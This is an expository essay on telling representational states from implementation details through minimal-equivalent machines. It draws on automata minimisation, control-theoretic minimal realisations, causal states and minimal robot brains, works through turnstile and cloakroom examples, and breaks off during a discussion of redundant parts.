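# Which Parts of a System Do Representational Work: Minimality Tests and the Line Between Implementation Detail and Functional Structure

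## The question, one example machine and the basic terms

In neuroscience, philosophy of mind and computer science, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system. A pattern of firing in a rat's brain may stand for the rat's position in a maze, and a number in a car's software for the distance to the car in front. But many states in a brain or program could be different without affecting what the animal or car does. One proposal for sorting these states is to find the smallest system with the same behaviour and treat only the distinctions between states that remain in it as candidates for representation. No single text sets out the whole proposal. Its parts come from automata theory, control theory, robotics, philosophy and research on trained neural networks.

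The problem arises even in a very simple machine. A turnstile sends a pulse to a counter each time a person passes. The counter controls a lamp, which must be lit whenever the number of people so far is odd. The counter has four states, 0 to 3. It starts in 0, and each pulse moves it to the next state, with 3 followed by 0. It therefore counts pulses modulo 4 (its state is the remainder when the count is divided by 4).

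| State | Lamp | State after one more pulse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | 1 |
| 1 | lit | 2 |
| 2 | dark | 3 |
| 3 | lit | 0 |

After six people, the counter is in state 2. Someone reading it can tell that the number of people is 2, 6, 10 or a later number in that series. This is more information than the lamp requires, since the lamp depends only on whether the number is odd or even. Does the machine represent the count modulo 4, or only whether the count is odd?

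The information in the counter does not settle this. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes a permissive sense, common in machine learning, in which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. In that sense the counter represents both, along with the number of times the turnstile's arm has turned. The review points out that this sense offers no way to pick one content over the others and does not explain how a representation can be wrong.

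The choice affects what counts as an error. Suppose a fault makes the counter jump from 0 to 3 on a single pulse. One person has passed, but the counter is in the state it should reach after three. This is an error if the machine represents the count modulo 4, but not if it represents only whether the count is odd or even. The lamp will still be correct for everyone who comes afterwards.

### System, state and behaviour

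In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby defines a system as a list of variables that an investigator has chosen, rather than as the physical object. A real pendulum has a temperature, a crystalline structure and a film of moisture, and nobody studies all of it. Part of the usual work of science is revising the list until the variables' present values determine the next ones. For example, Ashby pulls a pendulum 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter-second. The first two readings are 10° and then −24°, on the far side. But a pendulum released from rest at 10° is at 3° a quarter-second later. The list must therefore include angular velocity as well as angle, and those two variables are enough to determine what happens next.

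The list for the turnstile has three entries: the pulse (input), the counter's position (internal state) and the lamp (output). A *state* is the value of the internal variable at a given moment. Baker and colleagues use "internal state" as a neutral term for anything measured inside a system, whether or not it represents anything, and that usage is worth keeping.

If we take the counter off the list and keep only the pulse and the lamp, the present still determines the future, as Ashby demands, because a pulse always turns a lit lamp dark and a dark lamp lit. This would not hold if the builder had wired the lamp to state 3 alone, because a pulse would then sometimes light a dark lamp and sometimes leave it dark.

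*Behaviour* means the outputs a system gives for every sequence of inputs in a stated range. For the turnstile, the range is any number of pulses starting from state 0, including numbers too large to occur in practice. An *intervention* means setting an internal variable to a chosen value and observing what follows. If we move the counter from 0 to 1, the lamp is wrong from then on. The difference between these states is a *functional difference*, one that changes some possible later output. If we move the counter from 0 to 2, the lamp stays dark, lights at the next pulse, and continues exactly as it would have without the intervention. This is a *surplus difference*, which changes no possible later output. States 1 and 3 also differ only in surplus ways, so a machine with just two states, one for odd counts and one for even, would have the same behaviour. That machine is the *minimal equivalent*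 of the original, and automata theory has a standard procedure for finding it.

An *implementation detail* is any feature that could differ without changing the chosen behaviour. Examples are the extra pair of states and the choice between a toothed wheel and a pair of electronic switches. The *functional structure* is what remains: two conditions, a swap between them at each pulse, and a lamp that is lit in one of the two conditions.

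Under that definition, whether a difference is functional depends on what is chosen. If we add a second lamp that lights after every fourth person, the difference between 0 and 2 becomes functional, although nothing in the counter has changed. Baker and colleagues make the same point about a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is useless to the rat if it has to find its way through, but useful if it is looking for a place to climb out.

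The last two terms, *vehicle* and *content*, come from philosophy. A vehicle is an internal state or pattern that represents something, and its content is what it represents. Egan's *How to think about mental content* (2014) illustrates the pair with a device that adds. Its physical states map onto numbers so that entering the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to enter the state for *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. In the turnstile, the vehicle might be a wheel resting on a particular tooth, and its content might be that an odd number of people have passed.

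Egan adds that "mappings are cheap", and the turnstile illustrates this. Its four states can be mapped onto the four seasons, with each pulse turning spring into summer or autumn into winter, but nobody would conclude that the turnstile represents the time of year.

### Marr's three levels

Most discussions of implementation in cognitive science go back to the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who held that fully understanding an information-processing device takes three kinds of explanation. He illustrated them with a cash register. The *computational* level states what the device does and why. The register adds, because the rules shoppers accept for a bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods is irrelevant, a returned item cancels out) define addition. The *algorithmic* level gives the procedure and the notation it works on, such as Arabic numerals added from the right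 with a carry. The *implementation* level describes what physically carries out the procedure, such as the wires and transistors in the shop's register or a child with a pencil. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that these are levels of analysis, not levels of wholes and parts. They also think readers neglect the "why", which requires the investigator to study the device's surroundings.

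At the computational level, the turnstile's lamp shows whether the count is odd, perhaps because a guard sends visitors alternately to two doors. At the algorithmic level, the machine counts modulo 4 and lights the lamp when the remainder is odd. The two-state machine uses a different algorithm, which keeps one mark and flips it. The wheel or the switches belong to the implementation level.

The surplus difference between states 0 and 2 is an implementation detail as defined above, but in Marr's scheme it belongs to the algorithm. Marr also places the choice of representation at the algorithmic level, and insists that the choice is usually wide. A binary register and a decimal register print the same totals, but for Marr they use different representations, because each makes some information explicit and leaves other information hard to recover. For example, powers of 2 are easy to recognise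 in binary, and powers of 10 in decimal. Someone who follows Marr could reasonably say that the turnstile represents the count modulo 4, because its procedure counts modulo 4. Accepting the minimality proposal means rejecting this description, which I consider a real weakness of the proposal. The weakness is smaller if the chosen behaviour covers more than final outputs. Marr notes that algorithms for the same task differ in efficiency and in how well they tolerate inaccurate data, so a test that included timing or performance on noisy input would make some surplus differences functional.

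The boundaries between Marr's levels are disputed. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, objects that the implementation level lumps together a system's internal causal structure, the functions it serves for an organism, and its coupling to an environment.

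### One function, many materials

*Multiple realisability* is the thesis that one kind of function or mental state can have many different physical bases. For example, a mousetrap can use a spring bar or a sheet of glue, which have little in common except that they catch mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits this example to Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy of mind in 1967 to attack the view that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Putnam argued that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but that their very different nervous systems are unlikely to share a single physical and chemical state whenever they feel it.

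Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, counts two systems as different realisations only if their physical bases are "relevantly different", which rules out a second turnstile counter that differs from the first only in its paint. According to the Stanford entry, Putnam later argued that systems in different *computational* states could also share a mental state, and used this against the theory that multiple realisability had originally supported. A steel counter and a plastic one illustrate the earlier point that the material can vary, while the four-state and two-state counters illustrate Putnam's later point. The second pair is the harder case for anyone who wants to infer representations from a machine's internal organisation. In brains too, according to *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), many network layouts could presumably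 perform the same computation on the same input and differ only in how they encode their states.

Details of construction are still worth studying. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, imagine someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching games. People can play chess with coconuts in the sand, so the shape of the pieces isn't part of the rules. But on an ordinary board, the matching shapes of the front-row pieces are a good clue that they all move alike. Similarly, an engineer who opens the turnstile and finds a binary counter with the lamp wired only to its last digit learns, without testing any sequence of pulses, that the other digit is idle.

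### The proposal in two steps

A difference between internal states is functional if it remains in the minimal equivalent. A functional difference is also representational if it has the right relation to something outside the system.

The functional half has good mathematical support. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) considers deterministic systems whose states change under a robot's actions. It proves that, for any initial grouping of the states, there is exactly one minimal way to split the groups so that the current group and the next action determine the next group. Two investigators who start from the same grouping will therefore get the same answer. On the turnstile, grouping the states by the lamp gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and no further splitting is necessary.

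*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sets a related but less strict requirement. Each computational state attributed to a system must affect how the system behaves and responds when perturbed, so that it is more than an observer's label. All four positions of a toothed wheel would probably pass, since a push from 0 to 2 changes where the wheel goes next even though the lamp never shows it. The minimality test uses only outputs and keeps two states. Machine learning already values minimality in representations. Baker and colleagues describe the ideal as a representation that keeps all the information relevant to a task and nothing more. A state that falls short of this ideal is still a representation in the permissive sense, whereas the proposal makes meeting the ideal a requirement for counting as one.

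The condition about the outside world is needed because functional structure alone cannot separate systems that represent something from systems that don't. A bedside lamp with a pull cord turns on or off with each tug, so it has exactly the functional structure of the reduced turnstile, but few people would say that it represents whether the number of tugs is odd. Egan reports a view of Noam Chomsky's that relies more or less on structure alone. On this view, talk of a state "representing an edge" is a convenient label for the state's role in processing, and the state isn't about anything. Egan objects that far too many states would then count as representations, since intelligent systems are full of states that mediate between input and output.

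The right relation is disputed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three criteria: the vehicle carries information about the thing, the system uses that information for its task, and the vehicle could misrepresent the thing. Bechtel and Shagrir look for a shared structure. For example, a brainstem circuit integrates eye-velocity signals to produce eye-position signals, and eye position is the integral of eye velocity. So far, the proposal only partly settles what the turnstile represents. The machine does not represent the count modulo 4, but whether its two functional conditions represent people, pulses or nothing depends on the relation.

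### What hangs on the answer

For a device, the answer has practical consequences. If the four-state counter goes out of production, a repairer who believes that the machine tracks the count modulo 4 will look for another four-state counter, even though a simple toggle switch would work because only odd and even matter.

Scientists studying an animal can mistake information they can decode for information the animal uses. A standard method in neuroscience is to train a simple decoder to recover some feature of the world from recorded activity. Baker and colleagues say that success shows the information is present in a convenient format, but cannot show that it affects behaviour. Similarly, a decoder could recover the count modulo 4 from the turnstile's internal activity without error, but it would be wrong to conclude that this count drives the lamp.

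Artificial networks remove one obstacle, since researchers can record and alter almost anything inside them. Geiger and colleagues report that many authors have expected a good explanation of cognition to be a long way off even if neuroscientists had that kind of access to brains. A full record of every internal value does not show which differences between values matter. Baker and colleagues cite a finding that raises the same problem as the turnstile. In an image network trained only to name an object's category, a linear decoder can recover the object's pose from the intermediate layers, though not from the input or the output. The pose information may play no part in producing the answer, like the turnstile's other digit, or it may be a step toward the category. Researchers have to intervene on those layers to find out.

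## The smallest machine with the same behaviour

The turnstile has only four states, so it is easy to see that two would be enough. Automata theory, the mathematical study of machines that change state as they read inputs, has a general definition of the minimal equivalent that refers only to a machine's inputs and outputs.

A system's *history* is the sequence of inputs it has received since it started, and a *continuation* is any further sequence of inputs. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation z, the output after u followed by z is the same as the output after v followed by z. The continuation can be empty, so equivalent histories must give the same present output. For the turnstile, two pulses and six pulses are equivalent, because after k more pulses the totals 2 + k and 6 + k are either both odd or both even. Two pulses and three pulses are not equivalent,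 since the lamp is dark after two and lit after three. The infinitely many histories therefore fall into two classes, those with an even number of pulses and those with an odd number.

These classes can serve as the states of a machine. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. An input a moves it from the class of u to the class of ua (u followed by a), and in each class it gives the output that all histories in the class share. The rule for moving is consistent because equivalent histories stay equivalent after the same input. If some continuation z gave different outputs after ua and va, then az would give different outputs after u and v, so u and v would not be equivalent.

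John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the Myhill–Nerode theorem in 1957. It concerns *deterministic* machines, in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. In the theorem's original form, the only outputs are "accept" and "reject". A finite deterministic machine for a behaviour exists exactly when the histories fall into finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class.

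There can be more classes than outputs. Suppose a machine reads a binary number digit by digit and lights a lamp whenever the number so far is divisible by 3. A new digit d turns the number n into 2n + d, so the machine only has to store the remainder after division by 3. The lamp is dark after the input 1 (one) and after 10 (two). If the next digit is 1, the first input becomes 11 (three), which lights the lamp, and the second becomes 101 (five), which does not. The difference between remainders 1 and 2 is therefore functional, even though the lamp is dark for both. The minimal machine has three states, one for each remainder, although the lamp has only two.

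### Why there is only one

The histories of any deterministic machine with the right behaviour can be grouped by the state they lead to. Two histories that lead to the same state must be equivalent, because the machine will respond identically to whatever inputs come next. Each state therefore belongs to a single equivalence class, and the machine needs at least one state per class. If it has exactly one per class, the behaviour fixes all its outputs and transitions, so two smallest machines can differ only in the names of their states. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) illustrates this with a six-state machine whose six groups of histories fit inside three equivalence classes.

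Every deterministic machine that controls the lamp correctly, whether it has four states or four hundred, therefore reduces to the same two-state turnstile once we merge its equivalent states. The argument covers only states that some history reaches. If the counter's wheel had a fifth tooth that no number of pulses could bring into position, nothing in the minimal machine would correspond to it.

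### Partition refinement

Someone who has the machine's full table of states can find the minimal machine without comparing infinitely many histories. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010), in *Minimization of Automata*, describe a procedure that Edward Moore published in 1956. It starts by grouping the states by output. It then checks, for each group and each input, whether all the members move to the same group. If they don't, it splits the group by where its members move and checks again. When no group needs splitting, the groups are the states of the minimal machine.

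For the turnstile, the first step groups the states into {0, 2}, where the lamp is dark, and {1, 3}, where it is lit. A pulse moves 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 0, so every state moves to the other group. Neither group needs splitting, so the procedure stops at two states.

The result is different if the builder wires the lamp to state 3 alone:

| Round | Groups | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|---|
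| Start | {3}, {0, 1, 2} | 2 moves to 3, but 0 and 1 do not |
| 1 | {3}, {2}, {0, 1} | 1 moves to 2, but 0 does not |
| 2 | {3}, {2}, {1}, {0} | none |

This time none of the four states can be merged. States 0 and 1 take the most pulses to tell apart, because the lamp is dark in both and stays dark after one pulse. A second pulse lights it only if the counter started in state 1.

Each round adds at least one group, so a machine with n states and at least two different outputs needs at most n − 2 rounds. Continuations of up to n − 2 inputs are therefore enough to reveal every functional difference. This makes the check for surplus differences short for a known finite machine, even though the definition covers every possible later output. According to Berstel and colleagues, the running time of Moore's procedure grows at worst with the square of the number of states, and a later algorithm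 by John Hopcroft is faster.

An observer who can only feed in inputs, and who does not know how many states the turnstile has, cannot be sure of finding its minimal equivalent, because any finite set of observations also fits a machine that behaves differently on longer sequences. Zetzsche (2023), in *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning*, recounts Moore's proof that such experiments cannot identify a machine in finite time. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm avoids this problem by also letting the learner propose a complete machine, which a teacher either confirms or rejects with a sequence on which it fails. L\* then finds the minimal deterministic machine. Nobody can perfectly fill the teacher's role for a brain, so any claim to have found its minimal equivalent rests on assumptions about unobserved behaviour. The same applies to large neural networks, though researchers have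 based tests of language models on the Myhill–Nerode criterion.

### Continuous variables

Many systems have internal variables that can take any value in a continuous range, so they have infinitely many states. Control theory has a counterpart to the minimal machine for *linear* systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the current values and inputs. The *minimal realisation* problem is to find the model with the fewest internal variables that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The number of internal variables is the model's *order*.

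Here is a system of order two, where a prime marks the value at the next step, u is the input and y the output:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + u
x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + u
y = x₁

Suppose both variables start at zero and the input is 1 once and 0 from then on. Then x₁ takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, while x₂ takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Because x₂ fades slowly, someone measuring it could decode a good deal about past inputs. But x₂ appears neither in the output nor in the equation for x₁, so setting it to 100 would never change any output. All states with the same x₁ are therefore equivalent, and deleting the equation for x₂ leaves the minimal equivalent system, which has order one. Order zero is impossible, because a system without memory could not produce outputs that depend on earlier inputs.

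The remaining variable can still take many forms. Let z = 10x₁. Then z′ = 0.5z + 10u and y = z/10, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish this system from the one with x₁. The scale is therefore an implementation detail, but the order and the factor 0.5, which sets how fast the effect of an input fades, are part of the functional structure.

With more than one variable, there is more freedom. Change the output to y = x₁ + x₂. If the system is in the state (a, b) and receives no further input, the next two outputs are a + b and 0.5a + 0.9b, and these two numbers determine a and b. Every difference between states is now functional, and the minimal order is two. But we can describe the same system with p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂:

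p′ = 0.7p − 0.2q + 2u
q′ = −0.2p + 0.7q
y = p

This model has the same behaviour and the same order, and neither p nor q corresponds to x₁ or x₂ alone. Any two minimal realisations of a linear system are related by an invertible linear change of coordinates. This equivalence shows that the system must keep track of two independent quantities, but not that x₁ is one of them. Anyone who wants to call x₁ a vehicle in its own right needs some other reason for choosing those coordinates, such as a correspondence with two separate physical components.

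In control theory, a realisation is minimal if inputs can drive the system into every state and outputs can distinguish every pair of states. The first example fails the second requirement because its outputs cannot distinguish states that differ only in x₂. The requirement is exact, so with y = x₁ + 0.001x₂ the minimal order is two, even though x₂ contributes very little to the output.

### Random processes

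If a system's outputs are partly random, the same history can lead to different outputs. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) therefore compare probabilities. They put two pasts in the same *causal state* when both give the same probability distribution over futures.

Consider a process that emits a string of 0s and 1s. After a 1, it emits either symbol with probability one half. After a 0, it always emits a 1, so two zeros never occur in a row. Any two pasts that end in 1 have the same distribution over futures, whatever came before, and so do any two pasts that end in 0. The two groups differ from each other, since a 0 can follow a 1 but not another 0. There are thus two causal states:

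| Causal state | Next symbol | Probability | Next causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (last symbol was 1) | 1 | 1/2 | A |
| A | 0 | 1/2 | B |
| B (last symbol was 0) | 1 | 1 | A |

Predicting the process from its last two symbols instead requires three states, for the endings 11, 01 and 10. This doesn't improve the predictions. The endings 11 and 01 lead to the same futures, so they don't need separate states.

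Shalizi and Crutchfield measure size by how much information the states store on average, and *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) uses the same measure. In the long run, the process spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, so these states store about 0.92 bits. The three endings are equally common, so they store about 1.58 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally good predictor stores less. Any equally good predictor that stores the same amount has the same states, except possibly for pasts that have zero probability. As with finite machines, a state that mixed pasts with different futures would make predictions less certain, so each state of an equally good predictor can only group pasts that share a causal state. For Shalizi and Crutchfield, causal states record exactly the features of the past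 that affect the probabilities of what comes next.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also warn against confusing the information a process stores with the information its past and future share. In this example, the past and future share only about 0.25 bits, much less than the 0.92 bits a predictor must store, because the difference between A and B often has no effect. If the next symbol is a 1, the process is in A afterwards, whichever state it started in. A functional difference must be able to affect what happens later, but it need not do so on every occasion.

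Causal states have two limits for anyone looking for representations. They are groups of pasts, not internal states of a device, and the same string of symbols could come from a device with two internal states or thousands. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in an extremely weak sense, so finding the causal states of a recording is no substitute for intervening on whatever produced it. They also note that causal states are minimal only for predicting futures of every length. Predicting only a few steps ahead can sometimes allow more pasts to be merged, which is one way the result depends on the chosen behaviour.

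### How small a robot's brain could be

*A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to systems that act. It treats a robot's body and surroundings as an external system and whatever processes the robot's sensor readings as an internal one. Each reading changes the internal state, and a *policy* assigns an action to each internal state. An internal system with perfect memory would keep the entire history of actions and readings. Smaller ones sort histories into groups and track only which group the current history belongs to.

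A grouping is *sufficient* if the current group, the action and the next reading always determine the next group. Partition refinement checks this in each round. Sufficiency alone is a weak condition, since a single group containing every history satisfies it. The task therefore supplies its own grouping, for example into histories that meet a goal and histories that do not. The internal system's grouping must be a *refinement* of the task's, meaning that it never puts together histories that the task separates. A *minimal sufficient refinement* is one for which no coarser grouping is also a sufficient refinement of the task's grouping. Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022), in *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, say more plainly that removing anything makes the task unsolvable.

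In one of the worked examples, a robot moves around a ring-shaped track. Gates divide the track into regions, and every region has one red gate and one green gate. An observer receives only the colours of the gates the robot crosses and has to determine whether the robot has kept going in one direction. The colours alternate as long as it has, but if it turns back, it crosses the same gate again and the colour repeats.

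The task sorts histories into two groups, "consistent so far" and "not consistent", but this grouping is not sufficient. The histories red–green and red–green–red are both consistent so far, but if the next gate is green, only the second stays consistent. The minimal sufficient refinement has four states: no gate yet, last gate red, last gate green, and failed. Merging "failed" with another state would make it impossible to tell whether a history is consistent, and merging any two of the others would make the next state unpredictable. The observer doesn't need a map, an estimate of the robot's position, or even to know whether the robot is going clockwise. Sakcak and colleagues remark that engineers commonly make a robot estimate its full position and act on that estimate, even though a simpler system might be enough for some tasks. In such a robot, part of the position estimate could be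 unnecessary.

A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a predicted reading, and each state of a finite machine passes some tests and fails others. Sakcak and colleagues prove that grouping states by their full list of test results gives the minimal sufficient refinement of the machine's output. The states of a minimal machine therefore differ only in the readings that would follow from them. On the turnstile, the tests for a lit lamp reduce to whether the lamp is lit after an even number of further pulses and whether it is lit after an odd number. States 0 and 2 fail the first and pass the second, while 1 and 3 do the reverse.

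Minimal sufficient refinements exist under very general conditions. In *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022) proved that they are unique, apart from the names of the groups, whenever the system we are grouping is deterministic. A system that records histories meets this condition even if the world outside is not deterministic, because adding one action and one reading to a history always gives exactly one longer history.

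A robot that has to act has a unique minimal internal system only once someone has chosen its policy. Suppose the robot on the track can make one motion that takes it through green gates only and another that takes it through red gates only. It can keep going in one direction by aiming for green after red and red after green. The minimal internal system for this policy has three states, a starting state and one for each colour, because the policy ensures that the robot never fails. But Sakcak and colleagues note that several combinations of internal system and policy may solve the same task. A task therefore does not always have a single minimal internal system, and an investigator has to look at what the robot actually does.

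Weinstein and colleagues designed their framework to suit enactivism, the view that cognition arises from the interaction of brain, body and environment. They deliberately avoided attributing symbolic representations with content to the agents they model, so people who deny that such agents represent anything can use the theorem too. The theorem supports only the first step of the minimality proposal.

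### Where uniqueness fails

In a *nondeterministic* automaton, the same letter can lead from one state to several others. The machine accepts a string if at least one route ends in an accepting state. We can picture it as a set of units that are on or off, with several on at the same time. Such machines can be much smaller than deterministic ones with the same behaviour, but several different machines often tie for the smallest.

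In Zetzsche's example, a machine must accept exactly the two-letter strings over a, b and c whose letters differ: ab, ac, ba, bc, ca and cb. The minimal deterministic machine has six states: a start state, one for each possible first letter, one for acceptance and one for failure. A nondeterministic machine needs only five, since it can represent failure by having no active state. There are two such five-state machines with different structures, and *Nondeterministic Automata and JSL-dfas* (2020) confirms that there are no others.

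Both have a start unit, an accepting unit and three units in between. In the first machine, each middle unit turns on after one particular first letter. In the second, each middle unit leads to acceptance on one particular second letter:

| First letter | Middle unit on in the first machine | Middle units on in the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| a | "a came first" | "b will do" and "c will do" |
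| b | "b came first" | "a will do" and "c will do" |
| c | "c came first" | "a will do" and "b will do" |

A researcher recording from both machines would probably describe the middle units of the first as a memory of the last letter and those of the second as expectations about the next letter. The two machines accept the same strings and have the same number of units, and neither has a spare unit, so minimality gives no reason to prefer one description to the other.

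The number of candidates can be far larger. One example is the set of strings of a's and b's whose fourth letter from the end is a. The minimal deterministic machine for this set has 16 states, one for each possible pattern of the last four letters. The smallest nondeterministic machines have five states. There are 512 of them, by the formula in *Nondeterministic Automata and JSL-dfas*, and they differ in which optional transitions they include. Finding even one smallest machine can be difficult. Berstel and colleagues report that minimising nondeterministic automata is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), even if the alphabet has only one letter.

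Mathematicians can restore uniqueness by restricting which machines count, for example to the *residual* automata that Berstel and colleagues describe. Each state in a residual automaton must accept exactly the continuations acceptable after some actual history. Every behaviour that a finite machine can produce has a unique smallest residual automaton. In the example with three letters, the first machine qualifies. Its unit "a came first" accepts b or c, exactly the continuations acceptable after a. The second machine does not qualify, because its unit "b will do" accepts only b, and no history leaves b as the only acceptable continuation.

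Zetzsche lists other classes that also have a unique representative, so this result does not settle the matter in favour of memory. One of these representatives is the *átomaton*. We build it by dividing the sets of continuations acceptable after each history into the smallest pieces we can get by combining those sets with "and", "or" and "not". In the three-letter example, {b, c} and {a, b} overlap in {b}, so b alone is a piece. The part of the átomaton that inputs can reach is here the second machine, whose units look like expectations. Each restriction gives a single answer, but the answers conflict, and nothing in the behaviour favours either restriction.

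A defender of the minimality proposal can reasonably reply that the state is the whole pattern of active units. In both five-unit machines, the possible patterns are the start unit alone, three patterns after a first letter, the accepting unit alone, and no active units. These six patterns match the six states of the minimal deterministic machine. The two machines therefore distinguish exactly the same histories, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem holds for both. They differ in how they distribute those distinctions over their parts, much as the linear system could carry its two quantities as x₁ and x₂ or as p and q.

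The reply preserves the claim that the minimal equivalent reveals a system's functional structure, provided "functional structure" means the distinctions the whole system makes among its histories. But neuroscientists usually attribute content to something smaller, such as a cell or a group of cells, and researchers who study neural networks often attribute it to a single unit. To show that a particular cell stores the last letter rather than anticipating the next one, researchers need evidence about how the cell is connected and what happens when they change its activity.

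## What counts as the same behaviour, and as smallest

The uniqueness theorems apply once someone has specified a behaviour and a measure of size. For the turnstile, that means deciding which signals count as outputs, which inputs can occur, whether parts ever fail, how closely two sets of outputs must agree, and whether the steps in between matter too. Different decisions can give different minimal machines for the same hardware. That alone does not make the proposal arbitrary, since the distance to a town also depends on the starting point and is not arbitrary. The dependence becomes a defect when nothing about the system or its surroundings favours one decision over another.

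### Which signals count as outputs

Suppose the turnstile's counter stores its four states as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the lamp is wired to the last digit. Someone then connects a ticket printer to the first digit, so that tickets come out white when it is 0 and yellow when it is 1. Each state now gives a different pair of outputs, so the count modulo 4 is functional, as it was when we added a second lamp to the unchanged counter.

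Many ordinary functional properties depend on something outside the object that has them. A piece of metal stops being the key to a house when the owner changes the lock. Whether the counter does representational work likewise depends on the system's outputs, though anyone who thinks representation is a fact about the counter alone will find this hard to accept. In a brain, the corresponding question is which other cells receive a signal and respond to it. Anatomists and physiologists can investigate that, so it seems legitimate to consider outputs when asking what a part represents.

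An engineer could clip a voltmeter to the first digit, and it would read the digit just as the printer does. If the voltmeter's needle counts as an output, then any internal variable becomes an output as soon as someone measures it, and no difference is ever surplus. The defender therefore has to restrict outputs to signals that something uses in the system's normal operation. A designer's drawings show which signals those are for a turnstile, but there are no such drawings for a rat. Its brain also gives off heat and alters the local blood flow, which a scanner can pick up. Most people would not count the heat as an output, probably rightly, but the reason has to come from an account of what the rat is doing, which automata theory doesn't provide.

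### Inputs that never occur

Suppose people pass the turnstile only in pairs, and the guard looks at the lamp only when both are through. The lamp is dark every time the guard looks, so a one-state machine whose lamp never lights would match everything the guard sees.

Here a narrower range of inputs simply gives a smaller machine. It can also destroy uniqueness. Imagine a cloakroom machine that takes a coloured ticket, then a coin, and then either lights a lamp or leaves it dark. Only three combinations ever occur:

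| Ticket | Coin that follows | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| red | small | lit |
| blue | small | dark |
| green | large | lit |

Between the ticket and the coin, the machine needs different states for red and blue, because a small coin must light the lamp after red but not after blue. Green can share a state with either. If it shares one with red, either coin will light the lamp after a green ticket; if it shares one with blue, only a large coin will. Both machines need only two states, and both get the lamp right every time. But the first sorts tickets into "blue" and "not blue", and the second into "red" and "not red", a difference that matters to anyone trying to identify what the states represent.

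Computer scientists call such a behaviour *incompletely specified*. Two states are *compatible* if they agree on every continuation that both can receive. Green is compatible with red and with blue, but red is not compatible with blue. Compatibility is therefore not transitive, so the states no longer fall into separate classes. *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with seven states that reduces to three. Two of the seven fit equally well into one of the three groups or into all of them.

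Finding a smallest machine also becomes difficult. Renkin and colleagues note that minimising a fully specified machine is efficient, while the incompletely specified problem is NP-complete. The same difficulty arises in robotics with filters, which are state machines that turn a robot's observations into estimates or commands. Zhang and Shell (2022), in *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently*, value minimising filters partly because it may reveal what information a task requires. The reduced filter must match the original only on observation sequences that the original can process. Finding the smallest such filter is NP-hard in general, but easy if every state has a response to every observation. According to *On nondeterminism in combinatorial filters* (2021), researchers at first wrongly supposed that minimising filters and minimising automata were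 the same problem.

The cloakroom machine is a worse problem for the minimality proposal than a tie. By definition, the differences between green and red and between green and blue are surplus, but the difference between red and blue is functional. An investigator who deleted every surplus difference would merge all three states and break the machine. We therefore can't test each pair of states separately for surplus differences and then combine the results. The only separation found in every minimal machine is between red and blue, so a careful claim about what the machine must distinguish would include only that one.

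Testing the combinations that never otherwise occur could restore uniqueness, because a complete table of responses has a unique minimal machine. A real cloakroom machine does something when it receives a red ticket and a large coin, and an experimenter can show an animal stimuli that its habitat never contains. But some of the distinctions in the complete table may be accidents of construction that have never mattered to any customer or animal. Recordings from brains also always have gaps, and *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) points out that the failure of transitivity applies to partial data generally, since A may never conflict with B in the records, nor B with C, even though A and C conflict.

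So the choice of range is legitimate, but a range wide enough to guarantee a single answer may include distinctions that are irrelevant in the situations the system actually encounters. Restricting the range to those situations may leave several answers.

### Parts that fail

Suppose the builder gives the turnstile three copies of a single odd-or-even digit. Each pulse flips all three. A circuit then takes a majority vote, sets the lamp by the result, and rewrites the copies to match it. If the parts never fail, two of the copies are redundant. The copies can form eight patterns. Those with at most one 1 lead to the same later outputs as 000, and the rest lead to the same later outputs as 111, so partition refinement merges the eight into two.

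Now suppose each copy has probability *p* = 0.01 of flipping by accident between one vote and the next. A machine with one copy would go wrong 1% of the time. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip. The probability is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.000297 for exactly two flips and *p*³ = 0.000001 for three, which gives a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.000298. Over a thousand visitors, the one-copy machine would have about ten faults and the voting machine about 0.3. Removing the extra copies as surplus would therefore make the turnstile much less reliable.

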